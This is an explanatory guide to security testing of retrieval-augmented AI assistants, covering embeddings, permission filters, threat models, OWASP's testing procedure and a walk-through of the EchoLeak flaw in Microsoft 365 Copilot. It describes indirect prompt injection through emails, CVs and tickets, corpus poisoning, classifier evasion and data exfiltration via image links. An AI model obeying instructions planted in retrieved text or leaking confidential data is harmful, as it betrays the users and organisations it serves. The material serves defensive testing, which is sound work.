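# Security testing of AI systems: embeddings, retrieval pipelines and trust boundaries

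## How a retrieval system works and what a security test looks for

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model along with the user's question. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Used alone, it can draw only on its training data, which does not include last week's events or a company's private files. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval as the de facto industry standard for applications that answer users in natural language, because it adds data without retraining the model.

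Security testers check whether someone could make such a system disclose documents, give false answers or take actions that its owner never intended. The model can fail, but so can the programs that collect files, the database that stores them and the rules on who may read them, so a tester starts by tracing the path from document to answer.

### One document and one question

For example, a firm's staff might ask an assistant questions about company files. One file is a travel policy, a PDF in a shared folder. A sales clerk asks how much the firm pays for a hotel in Madrid.

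The first stage is ingestion. A program called a connector copies the PDF from its source, and a parser extracts the text. Software then cuts the text into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a whole handbook covers too many subjects for one search entry and would take up too much of the model's input. One chunk holds the paragraph on hotels. Cutting can make a withdrawn rule look current if it separates the rule from the heading that marks it as withdrawn. Finally, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

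The system then indexes the chunks by writing each embedding to a vector store, a database that returns the embeddings closest to a query. With each embedding it stores the chunk's text and metadata recording its source, its date, and which staff may read it. This preparation happens before anyone submits a query, and it exposes more data than any later step. Ammann and colleagues point out that the entire collection passes through the embedding step, so a firm that buys embeddings from an outside provider sends that provider everything, whereas a later query exposes only the passages that match it.

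When the clerk types the question, the retrieval system computes an embedding for it and looks for the chunks whose embeddings are nearest. Some systems then use another model, called a re-ranker, to compare the results with the question and reorder them.

In prompt assembly, a template combines the operator's standing instructions, the clerk's question and the retrieved chunks into one text, the prompt. In generation, the last stage, the model continues the prompt with an answer, which the application displays or passes to another program that acts on it. *AI security testing*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) AI Exchange, divides a penetration test into layers that follow these five stages, though it counts chunking and embedding as part of indexing.

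### Embeddings, similarity and filters

The numbers in an embedding are coordinates, so each text corresponds to an arrow, or vector, from a common origin. Training shapes the embedding model so that texts of similar meaning get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows agree. For a query vector q and a document vector d it is the cosine of the angle between them:

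cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator, q · d, is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The two terms in the denominator are the vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher number means more similarity (OpenAI, *Introducing text and code embeddings*). If every vector has length 1, the denominator is 1 and the dot product alone gives the result. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1 by default, according to its *Embeddings FAQ*. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi, 2026) gives the same dot product as the scoring rule of the original RAG design, which uses one encoder for questions and another for documents.

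Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the clerk's question has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the store holds three chunks, one each from document A (the travel policy), document B (a confidential board memo on cutting travel costs) and document C (the canteen menu). All four vectors have length 1.

| Document | Vector | Dot product with (0.8, 0.6) | Score |
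|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel policy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 | 0.96 |
| B, board memo | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 | 0.80 |
| C, canteen menu | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 | 0.60 |

A search for the top two texts returns A and B. The score measures only how closely a text's subject matches the query. It doesn't reflect whether the text is true, who wrote it, or whether the clerk is allowed to read it, so a forged travel policy could score as high as the real one.

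The system can compute every score when there are only three chunks, but ten million chunks would require ten million dot products for each question. Large stores therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only part of the collection. One common method links each vector to some of its neighbours in a graph and follows the links towards the query. This search sometimes misses a chunk that an exact comparison would have found. If a tester plants a document and it doesn't appear in the results, the search may simply have missed it, without any defence blocking it.

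The system enforces permissions with metadata filters, which are conditions such as "readable by sales staff" that a result must meet in addition to being close to the query. The results depend on whether the system filters or searches first. If it filters first, it removes B, searches the remaining documents and returns A and C. If it searches first, it finds A and B, then removes B and returns only A. Both orders protect the memo, B, but if the search runs first, an error in the filter would send the memo to the prompt because the system has already retrieved it.

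*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) calls the two designs filter-then-search and search-then-filter, and adds a hybrid class in which the check happens during the search. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) uses the terms pre-filtering, post-filtering and runtime filtering, and finds that authors define them inconsistently, especially "pre-filtering". So when a product description mentions pre-filtering, a tester still has to establish what the system does.

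Metadata also has to record anything the system needs to know about a chunk's origin, because the vector doesn't show its author or source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists uncertain provenance as one of the trust problems RAG creates and calls for research on retrieval systems that preserve provenance into the prompt.

### Threat models and trust boundaries

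No test can try everything, so testers first write a threat model, which sets out what needs protection, who might attack it and what access they would have. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system, an application or a piece of data.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends that each recorded threat include the attacker, the conditions the attack depends on, what the attacker does, and the consequences. For the firm's assistant, one entry might describe a supplier who sends PDF invoices to a shared mailbox that the assistant ingests automatically. The supplier hides a sentence in a PDF, and an employee who later asks about payments gets a wrong account number. Such an entry is close to a test case because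 it specifies where to put the document and what to look for afterwards.

An attacker's access matters as much as their goal. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) lists four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, query access (sending questions to the system) and resource control (changing documents or web pages that the model will take in at run time). The last two fit a RAG system best. The clerk has query access, while the supplier has resource control and may never see the assistant.

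A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's examples include the boundaries between the public internet and a private network and between separate virtual machines. Requests that cross a trust boundary often need identity and permission checks, and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted, validate it, or block it.

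Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, identify two essential boundaries in a RAG pipeline. The first is where documents enter the system, which matters because an attacker may have written them and they stay in storage. The second is where retrieved passages join the prompt, which matters because they can then influence the output directly. In the firm's assistant, the metadata filter is supposed to guard a further boundary between the clerk and the files that only directors may read.

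The same work uses 43 publications to catalogue 38 attacks, 12 of which involve document ingestion. The figures cover only published attacks, and attackers may focus on different ones in practice. Nouyep and colleagues also class preprocessing and vector indexing as internal modules with no direct attack surface. That holds only where outsiders cannot reach the index. OWASP AI Exchange treats the vector store's API and the document parsers as ordinary targets.

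Prompt injection is the attack most closely tied to the second boundary. The attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of the application's designer. NIST distinguishes two forms by who supplies the text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the instructions into the query. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places them in content that the system later takes in, and the main user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview.

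A planted document can mislead a model without containing any instruction. For example, it can state a false hotel limit, which the model may repeat if the document is retrieved. Ammann and colleagues list this attack, corpus poisoning, as a separate risk from indirect prompt injection, while NIST puts the poisoning of a knowledge base under indirect prompt injection. The distinction is useful because a filter that looks for commands will let a false statement through.

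### Penetration tests, red teaming and validation

Three kinds of examination overlap here, and vendors and agencies use their names loosely. The question that each one answers keeps them apart.

Penetration testing checks whether someone could break into a system and how far they would get. Under one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, taken from its guide SP 800-115, evaluators mimic real attacks, often with real attackers' tools, to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. According to the same definition, most of these tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access together than any one does alone. At the firm, a penetration tester might find that the search service answers requests without a login.

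AI red teaming tests whether an adversary can make an AI system behave in ways it should not. OWASP AI Exchange treats AI security testing as the part of red teaming that simulates attacks on the model to see whether it withstands them. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), instead defines red teaming as third-party evaluation of both safety and security. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, observes that the term is often used in a narrow sense that concerns safety, meaning harm from misuse or malfunction, more than defence against malicious actors. A buyer who orders "red teaming" may therefore get a list of offensive outputs but no findings about the vector store. For the firm's assistant, a security red team would plant a document in the shared folder and check what the assistant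 tells the clerk.

Validation of model performance checks whether the model does its specified job. The evaluator runs a fixed set of inputs with known good answers and compares the results with acceptance criteria. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends validation for detecting whether poisoned data has permanently altered a model. But if the set doesn't include requests for restricted documents, an assistant can answer every question in it correctly and still give a confidential board memo to anyone who asks.

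Testing a RAG system requires skills from all three. OWASP AI Exchange warns that many failures in these systems are configuration errors, such as failing to copy permissions from the source folder to the index, and that testers who only try prompts will miss them.

### Why these systems are hard to test

Retrieved text and instructions reach the model in the same prompt. The template may place the travel policy under a heading that marks it as reference material, but the heading is only more text in that prompt. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. David C accepts the comparison but warns against concluding, as programmers tend to, that the flaw can be fixed the same way. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language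 model has no equivalent, since all it does is predict the next token from all the text so far, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a complete fix. Training the model to give priority to instructions, or marking the data sections, makes an injection less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. If a tester tries five hundred hidden instructions and all of them fail, that is evidence only about those five hundred, and an attacker can rephrase without limit. A finding about which files, tools and mailboxes a successful injection could reach often stays useful for longer.

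The same input can also give different outputs. A model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and most applications draw from them partly at random, so one prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Changes to the corpus add more variation, because a newly ingested chunk can push an old one out of the top results. A flaw may therefore not reproduce on demand, although conventional testers expect it to. An attack that works one time in twenty will usually go unseen in five attempts. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to repeat each test on the configuration used in production and, for systems that act through tools, to report how often an attack succeeded rather than a single pass or fail. It adds that a low observed frequency is not by itself a reason to dismiss an outcome that would do great harm.

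## The OWASP procedure for testing a retrieval system

OWASP is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance and tools for software security. Its AI Exchange project is a collection of more than 300 pages on protecting AI systems, which contributors edit in a public code repository. The project's own *AI Security Overview* calls the collection the consensus on AI security and says that its material goes into ISO/IEC standards and work on the EU's AI Act. Because the pages keep changing, a tester who follows them should note the version's date in the test report.

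The Exchange's section on RAG appears to be the most complete public procedure for testing these systems. It lists eleven methods and four red-team exercises, and describes what to examine in each of the five layers of a penetration test. It is much more specific about where to test than about how many tests to run or what result counts as a pass.

### Eight steps and five layers

OWASP AI Exchange gives eight steps for testing any AI system:

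1. Set the objectives and the scope.
2. Study the system, including its model, its uses and how the owner deploys it.
3. Write a threat model.
4. Turn the threats into attack scenarios.
5. Run the scenarios, by hand or with tools.
6. Record the flaws and assess the risk of each.
7. Decide what to fix first, make the fixes and estimate the remaining risk.
8. Test the repaired system again.

The same list would suit a website, but in a RAG system an attacker can reach the model through documents as well as questions, and the corpus has its own permissions, which can fail even when the model works correctly. In step 3 the tester therefore lists every source of documents, each stage of processing, the retriever, any re-ranker, and the rules on which chunks each user may retrieve. The tester uses these five layers to decide what to test, including the separation of tenants, which are customers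 or groups whose data share a system.

| Layer | What the tester examines |
|---|---|
| Ingestion | Connector logins, document parsers, handling of malicious files |
| Indexing | Integrity of chunks and embeddings, write access to the index, outdated entries and caches |
| Retrieval | Permission checks at query time, separation of tenants, manipulation of the ranking |
| Prompt assembly | How the template separates and labels retrieved chunks, and whether it distinguishes them from instructions |
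| Output | Hidden instructions that take effect, disclosure of sensitive data, harmful links or code in the answer |

A tester who only types questions and reads answers can't tell which layer stopped an attack. If a planted document has no effect on the answer, the model may have ignored it, the parser may have dropped the text, or the search may have ranked it too low to reach the prompt. The result is evidence about the model's behavior only in the first case. If the parser dropped the text, a software update could remove that protection without anyone noticing.

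### Testing one stage at a time

To find out which stage is responsible, the tester puts a test text in a document, lets the real pipeline ingest it, and confirms that a search returns it before looking at any answer. Pasting the text into a prompt would be quicker but would skip the parser, the chunking and the search, all of which can alter the attack. For example, a parser may extract white text that a human reader of the PDF would not see, or chunking may split an instruction in half.

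To test permissions, the tester bypasses the model and queries the vector store or search index directly with different users' credentials, then compares the returned chunks with the permissions in the source system. At the firm described earlier, the tester would search for the subject of the board memo as the sales clerk and inspect the raw results. Some applications connect to the store through a single account for all users and apply the permission filter in their own code. For these, the tester has to call the application's retrieval function as each user, at the last point before the prompt is assembled.

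If retrieval returns any chunk of the memo, the system fails, even if the assistant then refuses to discuss the memo, because the Exchange considers the data to have already left the trust boundary. The application sends the chunk to the model, which an outside company may run, and the application may also log it. The refusal is also unreliable, since the clerk may get an answer by repeating or rephrasing the question. A correct metadata filter excludes the memo however the clerk words the query. The Exchange likewise recommends testing tool access controls separately from the model. The tester sends forged requests directly to the component that controls access to a tool, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions can't stop an injection.

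The RAG section reuses the Exchange's general prompt injection procedure to test for hidden instructions. The tester collects known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool, adapts them to the application, and pairs each with a way of detecting success. One of the Exchange's examples is a support ticket containing white text on a white background that tells the assistant to retrieve a database password. The tester checks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside, which can catch an attack that leaves no trace in the answer. The tester sends the attacks through the same filters as in production and also tries synonyms, other encodings and changes of format, because a filter may recognise only the familiar wording.

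The result also depends on which document contains the hidden instruction. A document that closely matches one question will probably rank first, which gives the instruction its best chance but reveals little about ordinary use. The Exchange calls for placing attacks in documents that realistic questions are likely to retrieve, and also in some of low relevance. A re-ranker, or a hybrid search that combines keywords with vectors, can bring up chunks that the tester didn't expect.

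To test for corpus poisoning, the tester adds or changes a document using only the access a real attacker would have, such as an account that can edit the wiki or comment on a ticket. They then compare the retrieved chunks and the answers with those from before the change. If a forged travel policy reaches the top results but the assistant still quotes the real hotel limit, the attack has succeeded at retrieval but failed at generation, though the assistant might answer differently on another run.

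Some prompt templates include each chunk's author, date or source, and the model may give more weight to a chunk that carries the finance director's name. In the provenance test, the tester compares the effect of the same text with and without forged versions of these fields. If the forged version ranks higher or changes the answer, the system relies on information that an attacker can write. One of the four red-team exercises is a larger version of this test, in which the tester varies the fields across a batch of documents to measure each field's influence.

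The test of stored embeddings simulates an attacker who has stolen a database password or a backup. With read access to the vector store, the tester tries to reconstruct the source text from the vectors. The test doesn't involve the model or the permission filter, so a system can pass every other test and fail this one. The result is most informative when the text and the vectors are stored separately. If the store keeps each chunk's text beside its embedding, as the firm's does, a thief who copies the whole database can read the text directly.

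Deleting a file from a shared folder doesn't necessarily remove its chunks from the index. A connector that checks only for new files would leave them there, and the assistant would keep quoting a deleted document. The tester therefore deletes one document, corrects another and restricts access to a third, then searches for the old versions. Caches need a separate check because they store recent results to avoid repeating work, and may still hold a chunk after the index is correct.

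In output tests, the tester checks whether the application makes links, HTML and code in the model's answer harmless before a browser or another program processes them. The model may copy such content from retrieved text. For example, a browser that displays an image contacts the server in the image's address, and that address can carry data to the server.

The procedure also includes conventional testing of the parsers, search services and other software around the model. This covers flaws such as path traversal, in which a crafted file path gives access to files outside the intended folder, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address of their choice, perhaps on the internal network. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), an early public audit of a RAG application, reports four issues in the open-source chatbot. Their possible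 effects include poisoned output, inaccurate document ingestion and denial of service, which prevents legitimate users from using the system.

After examining each stage separately, the tester runs red-team exercises that test the stages together. In one, a user with few permissions tries to obtain another group's documents, first by asking for them and then through hidden instructions. If the assistant can take actions, the tester checks whether text in a retrieved document can make it use a tool, for example to send an email. The tester also sends malformed and oversized documents through every ingestion route to see whether they crash the service or exploit the parser.

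### Numbers that the tester has to choose

The Exchange tells testers to define minimum coverage in advance, including the document sources, retrieval settings and permission boundaries. It doesn't say how many documents, questions or runs are enough. For prompt injection, it says only to run the test multiple times.

A simple calculation helps with the number of runs. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n runs is:

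1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works one time in twenty (p = 0.05) has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, and it takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%. An attack that works one time in a hundred would still probably not succeed in 59 runs. These figures apply to one attack against one state of the corpus, so repeating a single attack sixty times doesn't replace trying different ones. In its guidance on agents, which are systems that act through tools, the Exchange also warns that safeguards that hold on the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth or later, and it has testers run single-turn and multi-turn attacks separately.

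The pass threshold is clear only for permissions, where retrieving one forbidden chunk is a failure. An injection test fails if the owner can't accept the harm, given how likely an attacker is to present that input. The Exchange assumes that attackers know the published attacks, so the likelihood is high wherever they can type directly into the system. For planted documents, the likelihood depends on whether an attacker could discover the route and insert the text unnoticed. A successful attack can still count as a pass if it triggers an alert and the response is quick enough to limit the damage. Two competent testers could apply these rules to the same result, such as three successful attacks in sixty runs, and reach opposite verdicts. It is safer to agree the threshold with the owner before the first run, so that nobody sets it to defend a result.

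Other tests are even vaguer. The poisoning test checks whether planted content measurably changes the results, but the Exchange doesn't say how large a change matters. It also doesn't say how much text a tester has to reconstruct from an embedding for the system to fail. Recovering only the general subject of a text could be serious if the text is a memo about a dismissal, though it would do no harm if the text is a canteen menu.

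The RAG section describes the attacker's access but not their skill or available time. Testers could borrow a rule from the Exchange's procedure for evasion attacks, in which someone crafts an input that makes a model perform its task incorrectly. Under that rule, testers keep searching for a successful attack until they have put in more effort than the relevant attacker would be able and willing to.

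The Exchange illustrates the rule with a model that estimates a horse's age from an image. A tester who can only submit images and observe the results finds no feasible input that does serious harm. But the threat model includes an experienced machine learning expert who has several days, so the tester trains a substitute model on a database of horse images and searches for inputs that fool it. One of them also fools the real model and would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test. The same system would probably have passed if the threat model had assumed an attacker with one afternoon.

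For RAG, the tester similarly decides whether the attacker can obtain the embedding model and adjust a document until it ranks highly, before planting it. A tester who tries only hand-written documents has assumed that the attacker can't, and should record that assumption. The Exchange places little value on resistance to only simple rewordings of a working attack. Tools for producing variations are so common that such resistance deters only attackers who make no effort.

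### A test plan for one assistant

Suppose the firm has two departments, sales and finance, and both use the assistant. The assistant ingests a wiki that every employee can edit, except for an area that only finance can open. It also ingests a shared invoice mailbox through an email connector. Only finance may read the mailbox, but anyone outside the firm can send email to it.

The owner mainly wants to prevent sales staff from obtaining finance documents and outsiders from changing the payment details that the assistant gives. The threat model includes three attackers: a sales clerk with an ordinary account, a supplier who can send email, and a thief who has a backup of the vector store. The tester works on a copy of the system with the same model, prompts, tools and permissions as the real one, but fills it with invented documents so that the test exposes nothing confidential.

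The numbers in this plan are choices for the example. OWASP doesn't prescribe them.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Asks 40 ordinary questions, 20 from each department | Users can't get information they are entitled to |
| Ingestion | Sends ten emails and creates ten wiki pages, each with a unique code word, then searches the index for those words | A code word is missing, so later tests of that route would prove nothing |
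| Permissions | Sends 200 queries about finance documents to the retrieval function as a sales clerk | One finance chunk comes back |
| Hidden instructions | Sends 20 emails with test instructions, ten that closely match common payment questions and ten that match loosely, and makes 60 runs for each | Any run changes a payment detail or triggers a tool |
| Poisoning | Changes the hotel limit on a wiki page as an ordinary employee and compares 30 answers before and after | Any answer gives the false limit as policy |
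| Provenance | Sends two emails with the same text, one of them with the finance director's name in the author field | The forged email ranks higher or has more effect on the answer |
| Reconstruction | Spends two days on 100 vectors from a backup, without the accompanying text | The tester recovers a person's name or a payment amount |
| Deletion | Deletes one wiki page and moves another to the finance area, then searches the index and the cache as a clerk an hour later | Either page comes back |
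| Output | Creates a wiki page with a link, an image and HTML, then asks about it | The browser contacts an outside server without a click |

The normal questions come first because a system that returns nothing would pass most of the other tests. This step, which the Exchange calls positive testing, also shows whether a security filter blocks too many harmless requests. The code words make detection exact because they appear nowhere else in the corpus. The hidden-instruction test needs 1,200 runs, so the tester automates it. The permission test needs far fewer resources because it doesn't involve the model.

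The deletion test allows one hour because the tester and the owner have agreed that a change must reach the index within that time. Without this limit, the tester could not tell whether an old page that still appears after ten minutes is a flaw or an ordinary delay.

When the work is finished, the report should show what the tests covered as well as what they found. The Exchange treats an untested ingestion path as a finding in its own right. Here are some invented results for the firm:

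| Route or boundary | What the tester covered | Entry in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Text of wiki pages | All planned wiki tests | Failure: a clerk retrieved the page in the finance area from the cache |
| Files attached to wiki pages | Nothing | Finding: the parser for attachments is untested |
| Text of emails | All planned email tests | No payment change or tool call in 1,200 runs |
| Files attached to emails | Nothing | Finding: outsiders can send files to an untested parser |
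| Sales access to finance documents in the index | 200 queries | No forbidden chunk |
| Finance access to sales documents | Nothing | Finding: this boundary is untested |
| Backup of the vector store | Nothing, because the hosting company supplied no copy | Finding: the risk of reconstruction is unknown |
| Conversations of several turns | Nothing | Finding: resistance over a long conversation is unknown |

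The five untested rows in the report show a manager that nobody has examined the files suppliers send, although a supplier's PDF was the original worry. Without those rows, the report would show one failure and two clean results, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the assistant needed only one repair.

The Exchange ranks findings by whether a flaw crosses a trust boundary, whether it affects one document or a shared source, and what actions could follow if the system feeds an agent. The cache failure comes first here because it gave a clerk a finance page and could affect any page that someone moves into the restricted area. Email attachments should come next because anyone with the mailbox's address can reach their parser, although the tester hasn't shown a flaw there.

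### The AI Testing Guide and the RAG Security Cheat Sheet

OWASP has a separate AI Testing Guide, an incubator project under Matteo Meucci and Marco Morana. Srivastava reports in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025 and organised it into four layers: application, model, data and infrastructure. These are parts of an AI system in general, whereas the Exchange's five layers follow a document through a RAG pipeline.

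The file list in OWASP's own repository contains 32 tests: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. A secondary summary, skills.cat's *owasp ai testing*, gives 44, but its numbering for the first three groups matches the files exactly, so 32 is the better-supported count.

Only one test, AITG-APP-08, *Testing for Embedding Manipulation*, in the application group, mentions embeddings in its title. Other tests relevant to RAG include those for indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leaks and runtime exfiltration (the removal of data while the system is in use). No title mentions retrieval permissions, outdated index entries or forged provenance, although a broad test such as the one for sensitive data leaks could cover some of these. The guide also extends well beyond security, with tests for bias, toxic output, invented facts and users' over-reliance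 on AI. A team could use it to check the whole application and still need the Exchange's procedure for the retrieval pipeline.

The RAG Security Cheat Sheet, which the Exchange lists as a reference, is part of an OWASP series of short guides for developers. These guides mainly help people build systems safely, but a tester can also use this one to check that each recommended control exists and works.

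Testers can practise such checks on DVRAG, a deliberately insecure RAG pipeline. According to razashariff's *DVRAG*, it contains 25 vulnerabilities and 15 challenges at three levels of difficulty. The easy challenges include stealing another tenant's data, and the hard ones include reconstructing text from embeddings. The developer says that every vulnerability corresponds to a section of the cheat sheet, then still a proposal to OWASP, and to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

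Four of DVRAG's flaws suggest additions to the Exchange's RAG methods. Its search service reveals similarity scores, which an attacker could use to adjust a planted document until it ranks highly. All tenants share one cache, so one user can corrupt the answers that others receive, but the Exchange's cache test covers only outdated and newly restricted documents. When retrieval fails, DVRAG answers from the model's memory. It also keeps no audit trail, so its operator would struggle to reconstruct an attack. The firm's test plan could cover all four flaws with a few extra checks.

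razashariff also recommends DVRAG for checking whether a security scanner finds the flaws it should. It suits that purpose because the answers are known, but many of the flaws are blatant. None of its interfaces requires a login, and the administrator's password is written into the software. A scanner that finds these could still miss a permission filter that fails only when someone moves a page. It would also have to run on a sound system before anyone could tell how often it raises false alarms. The developer distributes DVRAG as a ready-to-run package and keeps the source code private, which makes it harder for users to check how each flaw works.

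## Finding the trust boundaries: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats. An outsider could send an employee a single email that made Copilot pass confidential data to a server the outsider controlled. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of the security firm Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw became public on 11 June under the standard identifier CVE-2025-32711.

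*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the account from Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, and reports that Microsoft found no affected customers. Ravia heads the lab, and his firm sells protection against this type of attack, so his claim that existing public guardrails don't stop it deserves some caution. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack step by step from public information but doesn't reproduce it. Both accounts therefore depend on Aim Labs' demonstration, though Microsoft's acknowledgement and fix support it.

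"Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. The victim still has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the attacker's email, but employees with Copilot ask it questions all the time.

GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the record that Microsoft filed. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attack would be easy and would seriously harm confidentiality. The gap comes partly from a disagreement over whether the attack crossed a boundary. Microsoft marked the flaw's scope as changed, meaning that a flaw in one component harms resources under a different security authority, while NIST marked it as unchanged. Microsoft also recorded a small effect on data integrity, where NIST recorded none.

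### Copilot's data flow

An employee types a question in an application such as Word or Teams. Copilot then searches the organisation's data through a service called Microsoft Graph and adds what it finds to the question, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Ravia lists the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history among the sources. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, generates an answer. The employee's browser or application then displays the answer with its formatting, links and images.

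Data crosses the organisation's edge in two places, even though only employees can use Copilot and Microsoft describes the data as staying inside the Microsoft 365 service boundary. Anyone on the internet can email an employee, and the attacker used an email to get instructions to Copilot. The browser that displays Copilot's answer can contact servers on the internet, and the attacker used it to get data out.

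Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. He regards EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Unlike those attacks, the one Aim Labs found does not require the victim to click a link.

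A tester can look for all three elements on a data-flow map without knowing of any specific attack. On such a map, EchoLeak crosses trust boundaries four times.

### Outside email enters the searchable corpus

Once an email reaches the recipient's mailbox, Copilot can search that email. Limiting Copilot to employees didn't prevent this attack, because the attacker never had to query Copilot. Reddy and Gujral assume that ordinary spam filters would let the email through, since it contained only text and no malware.

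Microsoft relied on a classifier, a model trained to detect injected instructions before they reach the main model, but it failed to flag the attack. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, because an injection can concern any subject and use any tone or language. A classifier also can't block every message that contains a request, because ordinary office email is full of them.

The tester finds this boundary by asking who can write to each source, as well as who can read it. An email containing a code word, sent from an outside account, would have shown within minutes that strangers could add text to Copilot's corpus. The classifier needs a separate test with both injected and harmless emails, some written by people who haven't seen its training data. The tester reports the attacks the classifier missed and the harmless emails it blocked. Even a low miss rate doesn't make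 the classifier a firm boundary, because an attacker needs only one email to get through.

### Retrieval places the email beside internal files

When the employee asked a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email together with internal documents. The control at this point, a permission check, correctly allowed the email because it was in the employee's own mailbox. The mistake was to assume that any two texts the employee is allowed to read are safe to combine in one prompt. No control accounted for the email having come from a stranger.

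The attack also needed Copilot to retrieve the email. A short email on one subject has one embedding, so it comes up only for questions close to that subject. Aim Labs used a long email on many workplace subjects, which the system presumably split into chunks with embeddings in different parts of the embedding space. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't give a retrieval rate.

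The researchers also considered altering the characters in a text so that a language model could still read it but its embedding would change. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. They didn't use this technique because Microsoft kept Copilot's embedding model secret and they didn't know which one it was, but the simpler method worked without that information.

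A tester can check for this crossing without using any hostile text. They send a harmless outside email to a test mailbox, ask a hundred ordinary questions and log the chunks in each prompt. If any prompt contains both outside text and confidential text, nothing is keeping them apart. The tester should include a long email on several subjects, because a short one could make the problem look rarer than it is. Only someone who can see the assembled prompts can run this test, and for a hosted product that usually means the vendor.

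### The model reads everything as one text

The model then followed the email's instructions and selected sensitive information from the rest of the prompt. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and Reddy and Gujral credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with demonstrating it. *Not what you've signed up for* showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its operator's rules.

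Ravia proposes a narrower term, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its prompt without the user's explicit consent. He compares this to a program with few privileges using a more privileged program to read files for it. He argues that a specific term can help engineers build a specific defence, as they did for stack overflows, a type of memory error, after distinguishing them from buffer overflows in general. In his view, the clearest warning sign in the EchoLeak email was that it referred to information outside the email.

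None of the failed controls that Ravia lists separated the texts inside the prompt. The design relied on the classifier to remove hostile instructions beforehand. The defences that Microsoft (2025) described the month after the disclosure include stricter system prompts and Spotlighting, which marks untrusted input so that the model can distinguish it from other text.

To test this crossing, the tester puts an invented code in an internal file and sends an email from an outside account with a harmless instruction about that file's contents. They then ask a question that should retrieve both the file and the email but doesn't call for the code. If the code appears in the answer only when the email is present, the email's text has caused the model to use internal data. Because answers vary, the tester has to ask the question many times with and without the email.

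Copilot also shows references to its sources, which could have alerted the employee to a strange email. The attack suppressed the reference to the email, which Ravia counts as another failed control. A tester can check for missing references by comparing those on the screen with the logged list of retrieved chunks. If the model decides which references to show, an attacker who controls its output can also control which ones appear.

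### The answer triggers a request to an outside address

The stolen data left inside the web address of an image, which the browser requested automatically when it displayed the answer.

Microsoft had two controls at this point. The first was a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it missed some formats that the display software accepted as links or images. The second was a content security policy, a list of the servers from which the browser may load content. The policy blocked direct requests to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses, and the browser reached the attacker's server through that service.

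The published list for images had 29 distinct entries, 11 of which approved every subdomain of a domain. Aim Labs searched the list by hand and first found a route that required the victim to accept an invitation, then one that required no action from the victim. Every entry belonged to a known service, but nobody had ruled out that one of those services would forward a request elsewhere.

The tester can check this crossing without the language model. They give the display software prepared answers that cover every link and image format it supports, with addresses on a server they control. They also check each approved domain for services that fetch from or redirect to other addresses. The test fails if the tester's server receives a request without a click.

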